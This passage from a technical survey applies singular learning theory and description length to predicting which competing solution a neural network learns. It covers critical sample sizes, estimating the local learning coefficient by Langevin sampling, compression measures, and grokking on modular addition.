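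If B fits better by ΔL per example, n examples favor it by n·ΔL in log odds. The solutions are equally probable when this equals A's simplicity advantage. For the learning coefficient, ignoring constants, the condition is n*·ΔL = Δλ ln n*, or

n*/ln n* = Δλ/ΔL.

Elliott and colleagues derive the same equation for agents, with the regret gap in place of ΔL. For description length the condition is n*·ΔL = ΔK ln 2, so

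n* = ΔK ln 2/ΔL.

The factor ln 2 converts bits to nats, the unit of the loss. The first equation has no closed-form solution in elementary functions, but it is easy to solve numerically because n/ln n increases for n above 3.

A single value of n* cannot separate the accounts. With Δλ = 10 and ΔL = 0.001, the first equation gives about 117,000 examples. A description-length difference of 168 bits gives almost the same number. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the loss gap and see how far n* moves:

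| Loss gap ΔL | n* for Δλ = 10 | n* for ΔK = 168 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 117,000 | 116,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,416,000 | 1,164,000 |

The first predicted n* grows about 12-fold and the second exactly tenfold. The extra growth comes from the logarithm, which rises from 11.7 to 14.2. Chance variation in the data can hide such a small difference. If B reproduces the true distribution and A is close to it, the total loss gap over n examples has a mean of n·ΔL and a standard deviation of about √(2n·ΔL). At n = 117,000 the mean is 117 and the standard deviation is 15, which moves the switch by about 14% from one dataset to the next. The two predictions for the smaller gap differ by about a fifth, so an experimenter would have to average over many datasets to tell them apart.

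The equal-loss test separates the accounts better because only one of them predicts a change in the odds. The unequal-loss test works best at small sample sizes, where ln n changes proportionally more. With Δλ = 1, reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 raises n* 18-fold, from 36 to 647. But the constants that the equations leave out also matter most at these sizes.

For agents, the predicted value of n* also depends on the units of reward. The posterior that Elliott and colleagues use multiplies the regret by n and by a constant β, and their equation for n* sets β to 1. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the regret gap by ten, which lowers the predicted n* even though the best policy is the same. The factor by which n* changes when the regret gap changes is therefore a better test than the value of n* at one setting.

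### A measured switch and the constant behind it

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked the critical sample size against the actual posterior in a small network. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions, then reconstructs them. It represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the arrow tips form a regular polygon. The pentagon, which leaves one input out, has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874, while the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. Both values of λ come from theory, not estimates.

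With Δλ = 1.5 and ΔL = 0.02055, the equation without constants gives n* ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues added a constant for the prior, which was a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 for every weight. This prior penalizes a solution by half the sum of its squared weights, which is at least 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon. The difference of 2.75 moves the predicted switch to n = 601. They then drew posterior samples at a range of values of n, with ten datasets for each, and counted the pentagons and hexagons. The switch occurred between n = 600 and n = 700.

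The agreement supports the free energy formula at a few hundred examples, but only if the formula includes the constant. Chen and colleagues say the constant terms are poorly understood and assume that the prior contributes the most. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions from the results below 400 examples, where they could classify the samples less reliably.

The experimenter also chooses the prior. Changing its standard deviation from 1 to 2 would lower the constant to 0.69 and the predicted switch to about 485, with the same network, data and solutions. Elliott and colleagues point out that a different prior can delay a switch or remove it. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) describes a similar effect in mixture models, where changing a setting of the prior can move the posterior to a distant set of weights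 with a different learning coefficient.

Another candidate, besides the pentagon and the hexagon, is a variant of the pentagon with a positive bias (an adjustable constant added to an output) for the input it leaves out. It has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.06180. By the same equation, it becomes more probable than the plain pentagon at about 1,600 examples, but the hexagon becomes more probable than both well before that. A correct prediction about when one solution replaces another can therefore never show in the posterior, because a third solution holds most of the probability.

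### What the constant can contain

The prior's penalty on large weights has no obvious connection with description length, but other parts of the constant might. One is c from the volume law, which measures how much room a solution has before the tolerance ε starts to shrink. If rules with shorter descriptions have more room, as the padding argument suggests for weights that store the text of a program, then c is larger for them. A rule that is ΔK bits shorter would then gain ΔK ln 2 in log odds. This would be consistent with the free energy formula, because singular learning theory leaves the constant open.

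The number of copies of a solution also enters the constant. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, leaves its function unchanged, so each solution occurs in many places in weight space. A solution that gives ten hidden units ten different roles has 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements, while one that uses five of the ten units and leaves the others idle has 10 · 9 · 8 · 7 · 6 = 30,240. The first therefore gains a factor of 120, or about seven bits. This effect can easily be as large as the description-length effect an experimenter hopes to find, and here it works in the opposite direction, favoring the more complicated solution.

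### Slope for one account, intercept for the other

Putting all the terms together gives

ln(odds of A against B) = Δλ ln n + ΔK ln 2 + other constants − n·ΔL.

If the losses are equal, the last term is zero and a plot of log odds against log n is a straight line with slope Δλ. Description length affects only the intercept, the line's height at log n = 0. Using base-2 logarithms on both axes leaves the slope unchanged and makes the description-length part of the intercept ΔK in bits. The learning-coefficient account predicts a slope equal to the independently estimated Δλ. The description-length account on its own predicts a slope of zero and an intercept of ΔK.

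Both can be right at once. Take a pair that the two measures rank in opposite orders, with A's description 5 bits shorter and B's learning coefficient lower by 0.5. The share of the posterior that A holds is then:

| n | Learning coefficient only | Description length only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 97% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 97% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 97% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 97% | 9% |

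If both effects operate, the preferred solution switches at n = 2^(ΔK/Δλ) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples, even though the two solutions have equal loss. Neither account alone predicts this switch. An opposite pair is easier to measure than the pair in the first table, because both solutions appear often over a wide range of n.

The intercept is weaker evidence than the slope. It is an extrapolation to a single example (log n = 0), where the free energy formula doesn't apply. It also depends on how the experimenter counts examples. For a language model trained on sequences of 100 tokens (the words or word pieces it reads), counting tokens instead of sequences moves every point 6.6 units to the right on a base-2 axis. With Δλ = 0.5, that lowers the intercept by 3.3 bits but doesn't change the slope. A better test of description length is to use several pairs with the same Δλ and different ΔK, and check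 whether the intercept rises by one bit for each bit of ΔK.

One source of error in the slope is the multiplicity term, −(m − 1) ln ln n in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024). If A has m = 2 and B has m = 1, this term adds ln ln n to the log odds. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, that raises a true slope of 0.5 to an apparent 0.61.

A small loss gap causes a larger error. Suppose two networks follow rules that give the same answers on the training data, but one gives the correct answers a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.998. Their losses differ by 0.001 per example, or 10 over 10,000 examples, while a Δλ of 0.5 contributes only 4.6. The line then bends, and the experimenter could mistake the bend for a change in the preferred rule. To keep the total difference below 0.1 at 100,000 examples, the gap must be below one millionth per example. Adding a little random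 noise to the labels may help, because the best probability is then below 1 and a network can reach it with finite weights. *Programs as Singularities* similarly mixes a small fixed chance of error into both the data and the model, though for technical reasons in its proofs.

### What to vary

The amount of data is the simplest thing to vary. The experimenter draws larger samples from the same distribution, so neither λ nor the description lengths should change. Here n is the number of examples, so training longer on a fixed dataset does not change n. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns against treating the length of training as n. In reinforcement learning, each update usually draws new episodes, so Elliott and colleagues match n to the number of episodes per update times the number of updates.

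Changing the width of the network can change Δλ without changing ΔK. For a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives λ = m(d + p − 1)/2 for a typical solution, where m is the number of hidden units, d the number of inputs and p the number of outputs. The formula holds up to a limit set by the number of distinct functions the network can express. With ten inputs and five outputs, each additional unit adds 7 to λ. If the formula also applies to a special solution that uses only four distinct units, which requires further conditions, that solution has λ = 28 at any width. Widening the network from eight units to twelve would then raise Δλ between a typical solution and the special one from 28 to 56. The learning-coefficient account predicts a steeper line for the wider network, while the description-length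 account predicts the same slope.

In the cheese task, the experimenter can set the regret gap almost directly. Elliott and colleagues place the cheese in the top-left corner in a fraction 1 − α of the episodes and anywhere in the grid in the remaining fraction α. Only the random placements contribute to the regret gap between a corner-seeking and a cheese-seeking policy, so the gap is proportional to α, and α = 0 gives the equal-loss test. Because the grid has only 14,520 possible states, they can also compute the regret exactly. But λ also depends on the data distribution, so the experimenter has to estimate it again for each α before using the equation for n*.

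Input encoding is harder to use because some changes affect only the constant. Doubling all the numbers in the input, for example, is equivalent to doubling the weights of the first layer, and λ does not change under such a smooth relabelling of the weights. The odds can still change, because the network's prior or initialization is not relabelled with the weights. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials on the intervals from −1 to 1, −0.75 to 0.75 and −0.5 to 0.5, and found lower estimates of λ on the narrower intervals. With enough data the true λ is the same on all three, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. This also rules out his suggestion that different coefficients give the same function on a narrow interval. A likelier explanation is that high powers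 of x are close to zero on a narrow interval, so changing their coefficients has little effect on the fit and the estimates come out lower. Only a change that makes the network compute something new, such as putting walls and cheese in one input channel instead of two, is likely to change λ itself. The experimenter then has to work out both description lengths again, because a program that reads the new encoding may also be longer.

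### What to hold fixed and how to identify the solutions

The comparison also depends on several conditions that the experimenter should settle before the first run:

- Both solutions must be possible in the same architecture. In a regression on sine waves, Lakkapragada compared a wide network that memorized the data with a linear model that generalized, and the memorizing network had the lower estimated λ. This says little about which solution either network would prefer, because the two estimates belong to different models.
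- The prior, or whatever takes its place in training, must stay the same across sample sizes. For a trained network that means the size of the initial weights and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that acts much like a normal prior. Changing these with n would add a trend to the log odds that has nothing to do with λ.
- The experimenter has to calculate ΔK without using the network. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) illustrates the difficulty. It studies images in which each of several cues is enough to predict the label perfectly, and approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of a cue by the smallest network that can learn the labels with less than 1% training error. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), networks preferred color, then scale, shape and orientation, whatever the architecture or training algorithm. A count of parameters is much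 closer to λ than to the length of a program. The result is therefore evidence for simplicity bias but not for description length over the learning coefficient.
- Each solution has to be a local minimum of the loss. If a corner-seeking network can improve steadily by small changes of its weights until it seeks cheese, it has no region of its own and no n*. For a minimum that is not the best one overall, Elliott and colleagues also need a condition on how much the estimated regret varies from sample to sample, and an experimenter has to check it case by case.
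- The list of candidates should include more than two solutions, with a separate category for networks that match none of them.

Every prediction above is about how often networks learn each solution, so the experimenter has to be able to tell which one a network has learned. This requires test inputs on which A and B behave differently. These inputs must stay out of the training set, because even a few would create a loss gap between A and B and turn the equal-loss test into the unequal-loss one.

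Chen and colleagues could classify their networks by looking at the weights, because the arrows form visible polygons. This is rarely possible with larger networks. Elliott and colleagues instead classify an agent by its behavior. They assign it to a type of policy if the distance between its action probabilities and that type is at most 15% of the largest possible distance. They can check every state of their small grid, but in a larger environment the experimenter would have to sample the test inputs. The experimenter should also fix the cutoff in advance, because a looser cutoff classifies more runs and can change the slope. The experimenter should not use the estimated λ to classify networks, because labeling the low-λ networks as A would guarantee that A has the lower λ, whatever the networks had learned.

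## Measuring both complexities in one trained network

To test the predictions, an experimenter needs Δλ and ΔK for the solutions the networks actually learned. The learning coefficient is a property of a particular setting of the weights, so the experimenter estimates it by perturbing those weights and measuring how the loss changes. Description length is a property of the rule, so they must estimate it from the rule itself or from the network's outputs, without using the weights.

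### Estimating the LLC by sampling nearby weights

The standard estimator of the learning coefficient λ comes from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), by Lau, Furman and colleagues. Suppose that, as in the volume law, the volume of weights near a solution with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ. Suppose also that a sampler draws weights with probability density proportional to exp(−nβK), where K is their excess loss and β > 0, the *inverse temperature*, controls how strongly the sampler favors low losses. K then follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. For the one-weight networks with losses x² and x⁴, this gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

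At trained weights w* the estimate is therefore

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the sampled weights − Lₙ(w*)).

The samples come from *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which amounts to ordinary training steps with added noise. The procedure is:

1. Train the network until the loss stops falling. Store the weights w* and compute their loss Lₙ(w*) on the training data.
2. Set β. The value with a theoretical justification is 1/ln n.
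3. Starting from w*, draw a small batch of training examples and change the weights by (s/2)·[−nβ·g + γ(w* − w)] plus random noise. Here g is the gradient of the batch loss, s is the step size, and the noise for each weight is normal with variance s. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*. It is the gradient of a Gaussian centered on w*, and γ is called the localization strength.
4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps. Discard the early part of the chain, before the loss has levelled off, and average the batch losses over the rest. The gradient computation already produces these losses, so recording them costs nothing.
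5. Subtract Lₙ(w*) from the average and multiply by nβ.

The batches must come from the training distribution, because λ depends on it. Adding mazes where the cheese is away from the corner would give the learning coefficient of a different problem. If the network was trained with weight decay, the loss in step 3 still excludes the penalty, as it did when Lau and colleagues studied regularized image classifiers. For agents, Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with regret and reweight each recorded episode by how likely the disturbed policy would be to take the same actions.

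### Settings that can spoil the estimate

| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size s | The weights barely move, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors build up, and the estimate is too high or the weights overflow |
| Localization strength γ | The chain can wander to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative | The pull towards w* hides the shape of the loss |
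| Chain length | The loss is still rising when averaging begins, and the estimate is too low | The run takes longer, with no loss of accuracy |

In Lau and colleagues' experience, the step size matters most. To check it, they use the acceptance probability from a related sampler, which rejects steps with too much numerical error. They compute it on perhaps one step in twenty, without rejecting anything, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. Their written advice for values outside this range is reversed, because a low acceptance probability means too much numerical error and so calls for a smaller step.

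Chain length is easier to judge, from a plot of the loss against the step number. The curve should be flat over the steps being averaged, and even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. A negative estimate can mean that the chain reached a lower loss nearby, or that w* was not close to a local minimum. In the second case, the network had not finished learning, so there is no λ to report yet.

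A worked example shows how much γ matters. For the network with loss x², the sampler's distribution is normal with variance 1/(2nβ + γ), so the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ/(2nβ + γ).

With 10,000 examples and β = 1/ln n, nβ is 1,086. The true value is 1/2, but the estimate falls from 0.50 at γ = 1 to 0.34 at γ = 1,000 and 0.09 at γ = 10,000. When a chain has problems, Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps and longer chains instead of increasing γ.

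Even γ = 1 can reverse a ranking. The network with the shallow loss 0.0001x² also has λ = 1/2, but at γ = 1 its estimate is 0.09, while the x⁴ network's is 0.25, so the estimator ranks the network with the higher λ as simpler. Reducing γ to 0.01 gives 0.48 and restores the true order, but the sampler then strays about twice as far from w*, and in a real network it may reach other solutions. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that using the LLC requires choosing a neighborhood size, and that a neighborhood's coefficient is the smallest coefficient at any point inside it. If the neighborhood around solution A includes a more degenerate solution B, the estimate for A may describe B instead.

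Urdshals and colleagues report that the estimates change with β, although in theory β cancels out, because multiplying β by some factor divides the average excess loss by the same factor. They cite a 2025 proof by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet that the temperature acts like the resolution of a microscope, so a sampler at high temperature (low β) misses fine structure in the loss. An experiment comparing two solutions should therefore use the same β, γ and s for both, then repeat the whole comparison at several values. If Δλ changes sign between those values, it can't support a prediction.

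Longer chains also don't remove the random error that comes from the particular dataset. The expansion behind the estimator allows this error to be of order √(λ/(2 ln n)), which is about 1.6 for λ = 50 and n = 10,000. Detecting a Δλ of one or two between solutions with λ near 50 may therefore require estimates from several datasets.

### Checking the estimator where theory gives λ

The best check on an estimator of λ is a model whose λ is known from theory. The most realistic such models are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. Miki Aoyagi derived their learning coefficients in 2024. A network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs has 200 weights, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 100. Aoyagi's formula gives 50 if the matrix the network has to reproduce has full rank, 47 if it has rank five,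 and 37.5 if it is zero. An estimator that cannot distinguish 50 from 47 here is unlikely to detect a similar gap between two goals in a maze agent.

Aoyagi's values are global learning coefficients, and the LLC at a particular solution can be higher. For example, if the target matrix is zero, one solution sets the first layer to zero and leaves the second layer invertible. Near that solution, the loss behaves like a sum of squares of the 100 first-layer weights, so the LLC is 50, even though the network computes the same function as at solutions where the LLC is 37.5. An accurate estimate can therefore differ from Aoyagi's value.

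Lau and colleagues ran this check on 545 randomly generated linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights. They used γ = 1 and chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps, keeping only the last 10% of each chain. The estimates followed the theoretical values across this range, and they stayed accurate when the chains started from weights found by gradient descent instead of the true weights. The settings needed tuning for each network size, with the step size falling from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest, and some chains still diverged. The data were synthetic and free of noise, so the check gives little evidence of how well the method works on a transformer trained on text.

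For nonlinear networks, Lau and colleagues could check only whether the estimates moved in the expected direction. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR10 set of small photographs, with five seeds per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. They advise comparing such estimates only between models that share most of their setup. Because the λ of a solution depends partly on how the optimizer reached it, A and B in an experiment on goals should come from the same training recipe.

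The estimates are least trustworthy for large language models. Urdshals and colleagues list three problems. The convergence theorems for this kind of sampler rely on conditions that not all neural networks satisfy. The role of β is only partly understood, and the theoretically justified value did not give them stable estimates. Their estimates for models with millions to billions of weights were in the hundreds, which they consider unrealistic.

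Their settings, γ = 300 and nβ = 30, may explain part of the third problem. By the formula for a single weight, a direction in which the loss is cx² then contributes c/(2(c + 5)) instead of 1/2. For c = 1 that is 0.08, and only directions with c well above 5 contribute close to 1/2. With the settings for the largest linear networks, where nβ is about 72,000 and γ is 1, the same direction contributes about 0.5 even for c = 0.001. Estimates made with such different settings don't measure the same thing, so comparing them wouldn't show which model is simpler.

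### Description length from a formula

Description length can be measured most cleanly on a Boolean function, which takes several yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output. With ten inputs there are only 1,024 cases, so the experimenter can run the trained network on all of them and record its outputs in a *truth table*. This table is the rule the network learned, including how it treats inputs it never trained on.

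One measure of the rule's complexity is the length of its shortest formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF). A DNF formula is a list of clauses joined by "or", and each clause joins inputs or their negations by "and". For example, "(a and not b) or c" has two clauses and mentions three inputs. In the Oxford thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) proved a one-to-one correspondence between such formulas and a class of networks with discrete weights. The length of the shortest formula corresponds to the smallest weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights, that such a network needs to compute the rule.

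In a network whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, a longer formula needs more nonzero weights. Each hidden unit can check one clause, with weight 1 for an input that must be true, −1 for one that must be false and 0 for one that doesn't matter. The output unit fires if any clause is satisfied. For "(a and not b) or c", three nonzero weights lead into the hidden units and two lead out, so the sum of squared weights is 5, the number of input mentions plus the number of clauses.

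Mingard also shows that random weights produce functions with short formulas exponentially more often than functions with long ones, that functions with long formulas are not learnable, and that weight decay acts as a penalty on formula length. The padding argument works here because a short formula leaves more of the weights free. The weights are discrete, so there is no λ to compare with description length. The result supports description length as a predictor for these networks, but it measures length in a language that matches the architecture exactly, and ordinary networks have no such language.

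In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) trained the discrete networks with a Monte Carlo algorithm, a random-sampling method, instead of ordinary gradient descent. They could predict the course of training and watch interpretable features form. This makes the model useful for tracing how a bias arises, but it is unclear how far the same bias governs networks trained with gradient descent.

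For an ordinary trained network, the experimenter should compute the shortest formula from the truth table rather than the weight norm, because the correspondence concerns the smallest possible norm and a trained network can have a much larger one. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) explains how networks compute Boolean expressions by analyzing the sign patterns in their weights and biases. A formula found this way may also be longer than the shortest one for the same function, because it describes the method one network uses.

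### Description length from a compressed truth table

Another measure compresses the truth table's outputs, written as a string of zeros and ones. *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, a common choice, counts the new pieces a compressor needs if it can copy any stretch that has already appeared. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) cites earlier work in which this kind of measure correlated well with the number of operations in a Boolean expression, and also correlated with an estimate of how densely a network's decision boundaries fill the space of inputs.

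The correlation has exceptions, and an appendix to Mingard's thesis covers the differences between the two measures. The extreme case is parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true. For ten inputs, its shortest DNF formula has 512 clauses that each mention all ten inputs. That makes 5,120 mentions, the most that any function of ten inputs needs. But its truth table is very regular in the usual row order. Each time the table doubles in length, the new half consists of two pieces that have already appeared, so about 20 copies are enough to produce all 1,024 entries.

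That regularity depends on the order of the rows. The function "the first input is true" has a table of 512 zeros followed by 512 ones, which compresses to almost nothing. If the rows are in random order, the same function becomes a string that looks random and barely compresses. General-purpose file compressors also add overhead, which matters for small tables. The gzip header and trailer alone take 144 bits, more than the 128-bit table of a function with seven inputs.

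A measured K also doesn't translate directly into odds. Mingard finds that the probability that random weights produce a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f)), where K is a complexity measure of this kind and a depends on the spread of the initial weights. For small spreads a is 1, but it falls below 1 in the chaotic regime, where networks generalize poorly. With a = 0.5, a difference of ten bits would give odds of only 32 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. These odds are only a guide because the formula is an upper bound. The experimenter has to keep the initial weight spread fixed and should check whether a = 1.

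### Program length and the choice of language

The goal "reach the cheese" has no short truth table, because an agent can meet a very large number of mazes. The experimenter instead has to write programs for the goal in a fixed language and count their symbols. No general method can prove that a program is the shortest, so each count is only an upper bound on the description length. A difference between the counts for two goals may therefore reflect how hard the experimenter searched for short programs.

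The language matters at least as much. Suppose it has up to 16 symbols, so that each takes four bits. They include the mouse's row and column, the cheese's row and column, the number zero, comparisons, "if", "else" and the four moves. In an open grid, the corner goal is "if row > 0 up else left", which has seven symbols and takes 28 bits. The cheese goal has to compare the mouse's position with the cheese's in both directions:

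if row > cheese-row up else if row < cheese-row down else if column > cheese-column left else right

This has 19 symbols and takes 76 bits. The corner goal is simpler by 48 bits.

If the language also contains the symbols "toward" and "cheese", which still fit within the limit of 16 symbols, the cheese goal can be written as "toward cheese" in 8 bits. The corner goal still takes 28 bits, 20 more than the cheese goal. The prediction changes from overwhelming odds for the corner to about a million to one for the cheese, even though the network, the mazes and the goals are the same.

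Logical formulas have the same weakness. Suppose there are ten pairs of inputs. In DNF, the function "at least one pair is entirely true" has length 20, counting each appearance of an input. The function "every pair contains at least one true input" needs 1,024 clauses of ten inputs each, for a length of 10,240. In *conjunctive normal form*, which joins "or" clauses with "and", the two lengths are swapped. DNF suits a network with one hidden layer of clause detectors, but choosing it for that reason makes the description length depend on the architecture.

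The two small languages above rank the open grid's goals in opposite orders, so the open grid is a poor test of the description-length account.

### Why compressed weights are not an independent measure

One could avoid these choices by compressing the trained network itself and treating the compressed size as its description length. The singular code theorem gives a theoretical reason to expect this size to track λ. Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on the Pythia language models, a family trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, and left out later checkpoints because training appeared to become unstable.

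Their main method was *quantization*, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, or levels. They defined the critical number of levels as the smallest number at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. A less compressible model needs more levels. For each model, they compared the critical number with the estimated LLC at different checkpoints. Straight lines fitted the relation with R² of 0.98 or more (1 is a perfect fit), and other loss tolerances gave curves of a similar shape.

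The theory behind this treats the rounding as a grid in weight space and asks how coarse it can be before a cell no longer fits into the region of acceptable loss. For d weights and a tolerated rise ε, the answer is about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

The formula leaves out the constant of the volume law. With λ in the hundreds, d in the billions and ε = 0.5, it predicts far less than one bit per weight, which the rounding scheme cannot represent. The formula can therefore explain at most why compressibility rises with the LLC, not how many bits a model needs. It also predicts that the number of bits is linear in λ, which makes the number of levels exponential in λ. The paper's results describe the number of levels as linear, while its introduction describes a linear relation with compressibility measured in bits. These two relations are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of λ.

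The relation also fails or weakens in several places:

- The linear fits cover only part of the training run. Urdshals and colleagues excluded some checkpoints from them, and at step 90,000 their quantization method failed for the models with 14 and 70 million weights.
- When they set the largest allowed value to the largest weight instead of choosing it to minimize the loss, the linear fits were worse.
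- In *factorization*, which replaces weight matrices by products of smaller ones, the fraction of weights that a model needed mostly rose with the LLC. For the 6.9-billion-weight model it levelled off late in training while the LLC kept rising.
- Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less random noise if the noise was proportional to each weight. With noise of the same size for all weights the pattern was messier, probably because the weights themselves grew during training.
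- Removing whole attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, gave such jagged curves that they did not plot them against the LLC.

Even the strong fits don't show that compressibility follows λ in particular. In most of the models, the estimated LLC rose almost steadily during training, and the critical number of levels looks much the same plotted against the training step as against the LLC. Any quantity that grows steadily during training would show a similar relation. Testing for a specific link to λ would require comparing networks with the same loss and the same amount of training but different learning coefficients. Competing solutions would allow this comparison.

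Still, the theorem and the Pythia results agree, so compressed weights cannot serve as the rival measure. The compression measure researchers have applied to grokking networks, which memorize their training data and generalize much later, has the same problem.

An experimenter can detect a measure of this kind by applying it to two networks that have different weights but give the same output on every possible input. A description length must be the same for both, because they compute the same rule. The two linear networks that compute zero have different LLCs, 50 and 37.5, and a good compressor of weights should also give them different lengths. Formula length, the compressed truth table and program length all pass this test if the experimenter computes them from the outputs or from the rule.

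## Memorizing against generalizing in modular addition

Researchers have studied *modular addition* more than any other task with competing solutions. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime number, and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 53, the pair (50, 10) gives 60 − 53 = 7. The network trains on a fraction of the p² possible pairs (2,809 for p = 53). It can fit these training pairs by *memorizing*, or storing an answer for each one, or by *generalizing*, or learning a rule that works for every possible pair. Both can bring the training loss to zero. On pairs left out of training, the rule is always right, while memorizing gives the right answer about one time in 53.

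Networks often memorize the training pairs first and generalize much later, which is called *grokking*. Training accuracy reaches 100% early, while accuracy on the unseen test pairs stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the delay as the time the network takes to fit the test pairs divided by the time it takes to fit the training pairs.

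The delay between memorizing and generalizing depends heavily on the set-up. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), networks trained on 20% of the pairs at p = 97 (1,882 of 9,409) memorized first, while networks trained on larger fractions showed no delay. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that, with the same data and architecture, increasing the scale of the initial weights moves a network smoothly from ordinary learning to grokking. The initial weights affect neither a solution's description length nor its learning coefficient, so the length of the delay doesn't measure either.

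*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) notes, from earlier work that analyzed the inner workings of such networks, that the rule they learn places the numbers on a circle. The network turns a into an angle θ_a = 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and does the same for b. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is correct. Neurons that square their input can do the addition, because (cos θ_a + cos θ_b)² contains the product cos θ_a cos θ_b, and such products combine into the cosine of a sum. Six neurons with suitably shifted angles are enough for one frequency, since their unwanted terms cancel. A network that must output exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others needs every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. For p = 53, that is 26 frequencies, so 156 neurons are enough.

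### How the two measures rank the solutions

The rule has by far the shorter description. In a language with ordinary arithmetic, "(a + b) mod 53" takes well under 100 bits, while a table of all 2,809 answers takes about 16,100, because each answer needs log₂ 53 ≈ 5.7 bits. A shorter program than the table could imitate a memorizing network by calculating the sum for the training pairs and giving one fixed answer for the rest, but it would still have to list the training pairs. If the experimenter drew 40% of the pairs at random, that list takes about 2,700 bits. With a gap this large, the choice of language matters much less than it did for the cheese and the corner.

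The learning coefficient λ should favor the rule too, for a similar reason. A memorizing network has to store something for each training pair, and the number of pairs grows with p², while the rule only requires placing p numbers on circles. Lakkapragada took his network from a 2023 hackathon project by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob, who found that the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) of generalizing networks grew linearly with p. For networks trained on a random operation, which they could only memorize, the estimates grew roughly quadratically. Because the memorizing networks were trained on a different task, the project did not compare two solutions that fit the same data.

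*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Ben Cullen and colleagues) derives formulas for both the memorizing and the generalizing solutions in a network with one hidden layer. The network has 2p inputs, which mark the values of a and b, K hidden neurons that square their input, and p outputs. Training minimizes the squared error.

For memorizing, they assume that the hidden layer stays at its random starting values while the output weights learn to fit the data. The learning coefficient is then ½p·min(l, K), where l is the number of independent functions that such neurons can produce. They bound this between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. For generalizing, they let both layers vary, and the earlier formula for a generic solution, one with no special relations among its neurons, gives ½K(3p − 1). Each neuron has 3p weights but contributes only 3p − 1 dimensions, because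 doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the function unchanged.

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the width of their main experiment, the formulas give:

| Solution | Formula | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, hidden layer frozen, lower limit | ½p(2p − 1) | 2,783 |
| Memorizing, hidden layer frozen, upper limit | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Generic solution, both layers free | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |
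| Rule built from 156 distinct neurons | ½·156·(3p − 1) | 12,324 |

The value of 80,896 for the generalizing solution isn't comparable with the maximum of 27,136 for memorizing solutions, because they count different weights. The memorizing value assumes a frozen hidden layer, which leaves only the 53 · 1,024 = 54,272 output weights to count, and 27,136 is half of these. The generalizing value comes from a generic formula that counts the weights of both layers. That formula contains nothing specific to generalizing, so it would also give 80,896 for a memorizing network whose hidden layer isn't frozen. Comparing the two values directly would make the generalizing solution about three times as complex as the most complex memorizing one, which is the opposite of what Cullen and colleagues conclude.

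The expected order can return if the rule uses few distinct neurons. As noted earlier, the formula may then apply with K replaced by the number of distinct neurons. Each distinct neuron adds 79 to λ, so the rule has a lower λ than the upper limit for memorizing if it uses at most 343 of them. To stay below the lower limit, it could use only 35. The upper limit is the relevant one at this width because squares of sums can produce any function on the 2,809 pairs, so l is 2,809 and K is smaller than l. The construction uses 156 neurons, well below 343.

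That still doesn't prove that the rule has the lower learning coefficient, because the other 868 neurons can add to it. Moving an idle neuron's input and output weights away from zero together changes the network's output. The loss then grows roughly as the squared size of the output weights times the fourth power of the size of the input weights, which adds about 26 to λ if the neuron acts alone. All 868 could add about 23,000, raising the upper bound on the rule's λ to about 35,000. The true value may be much lower, since the neurons can cancel each other's effects.

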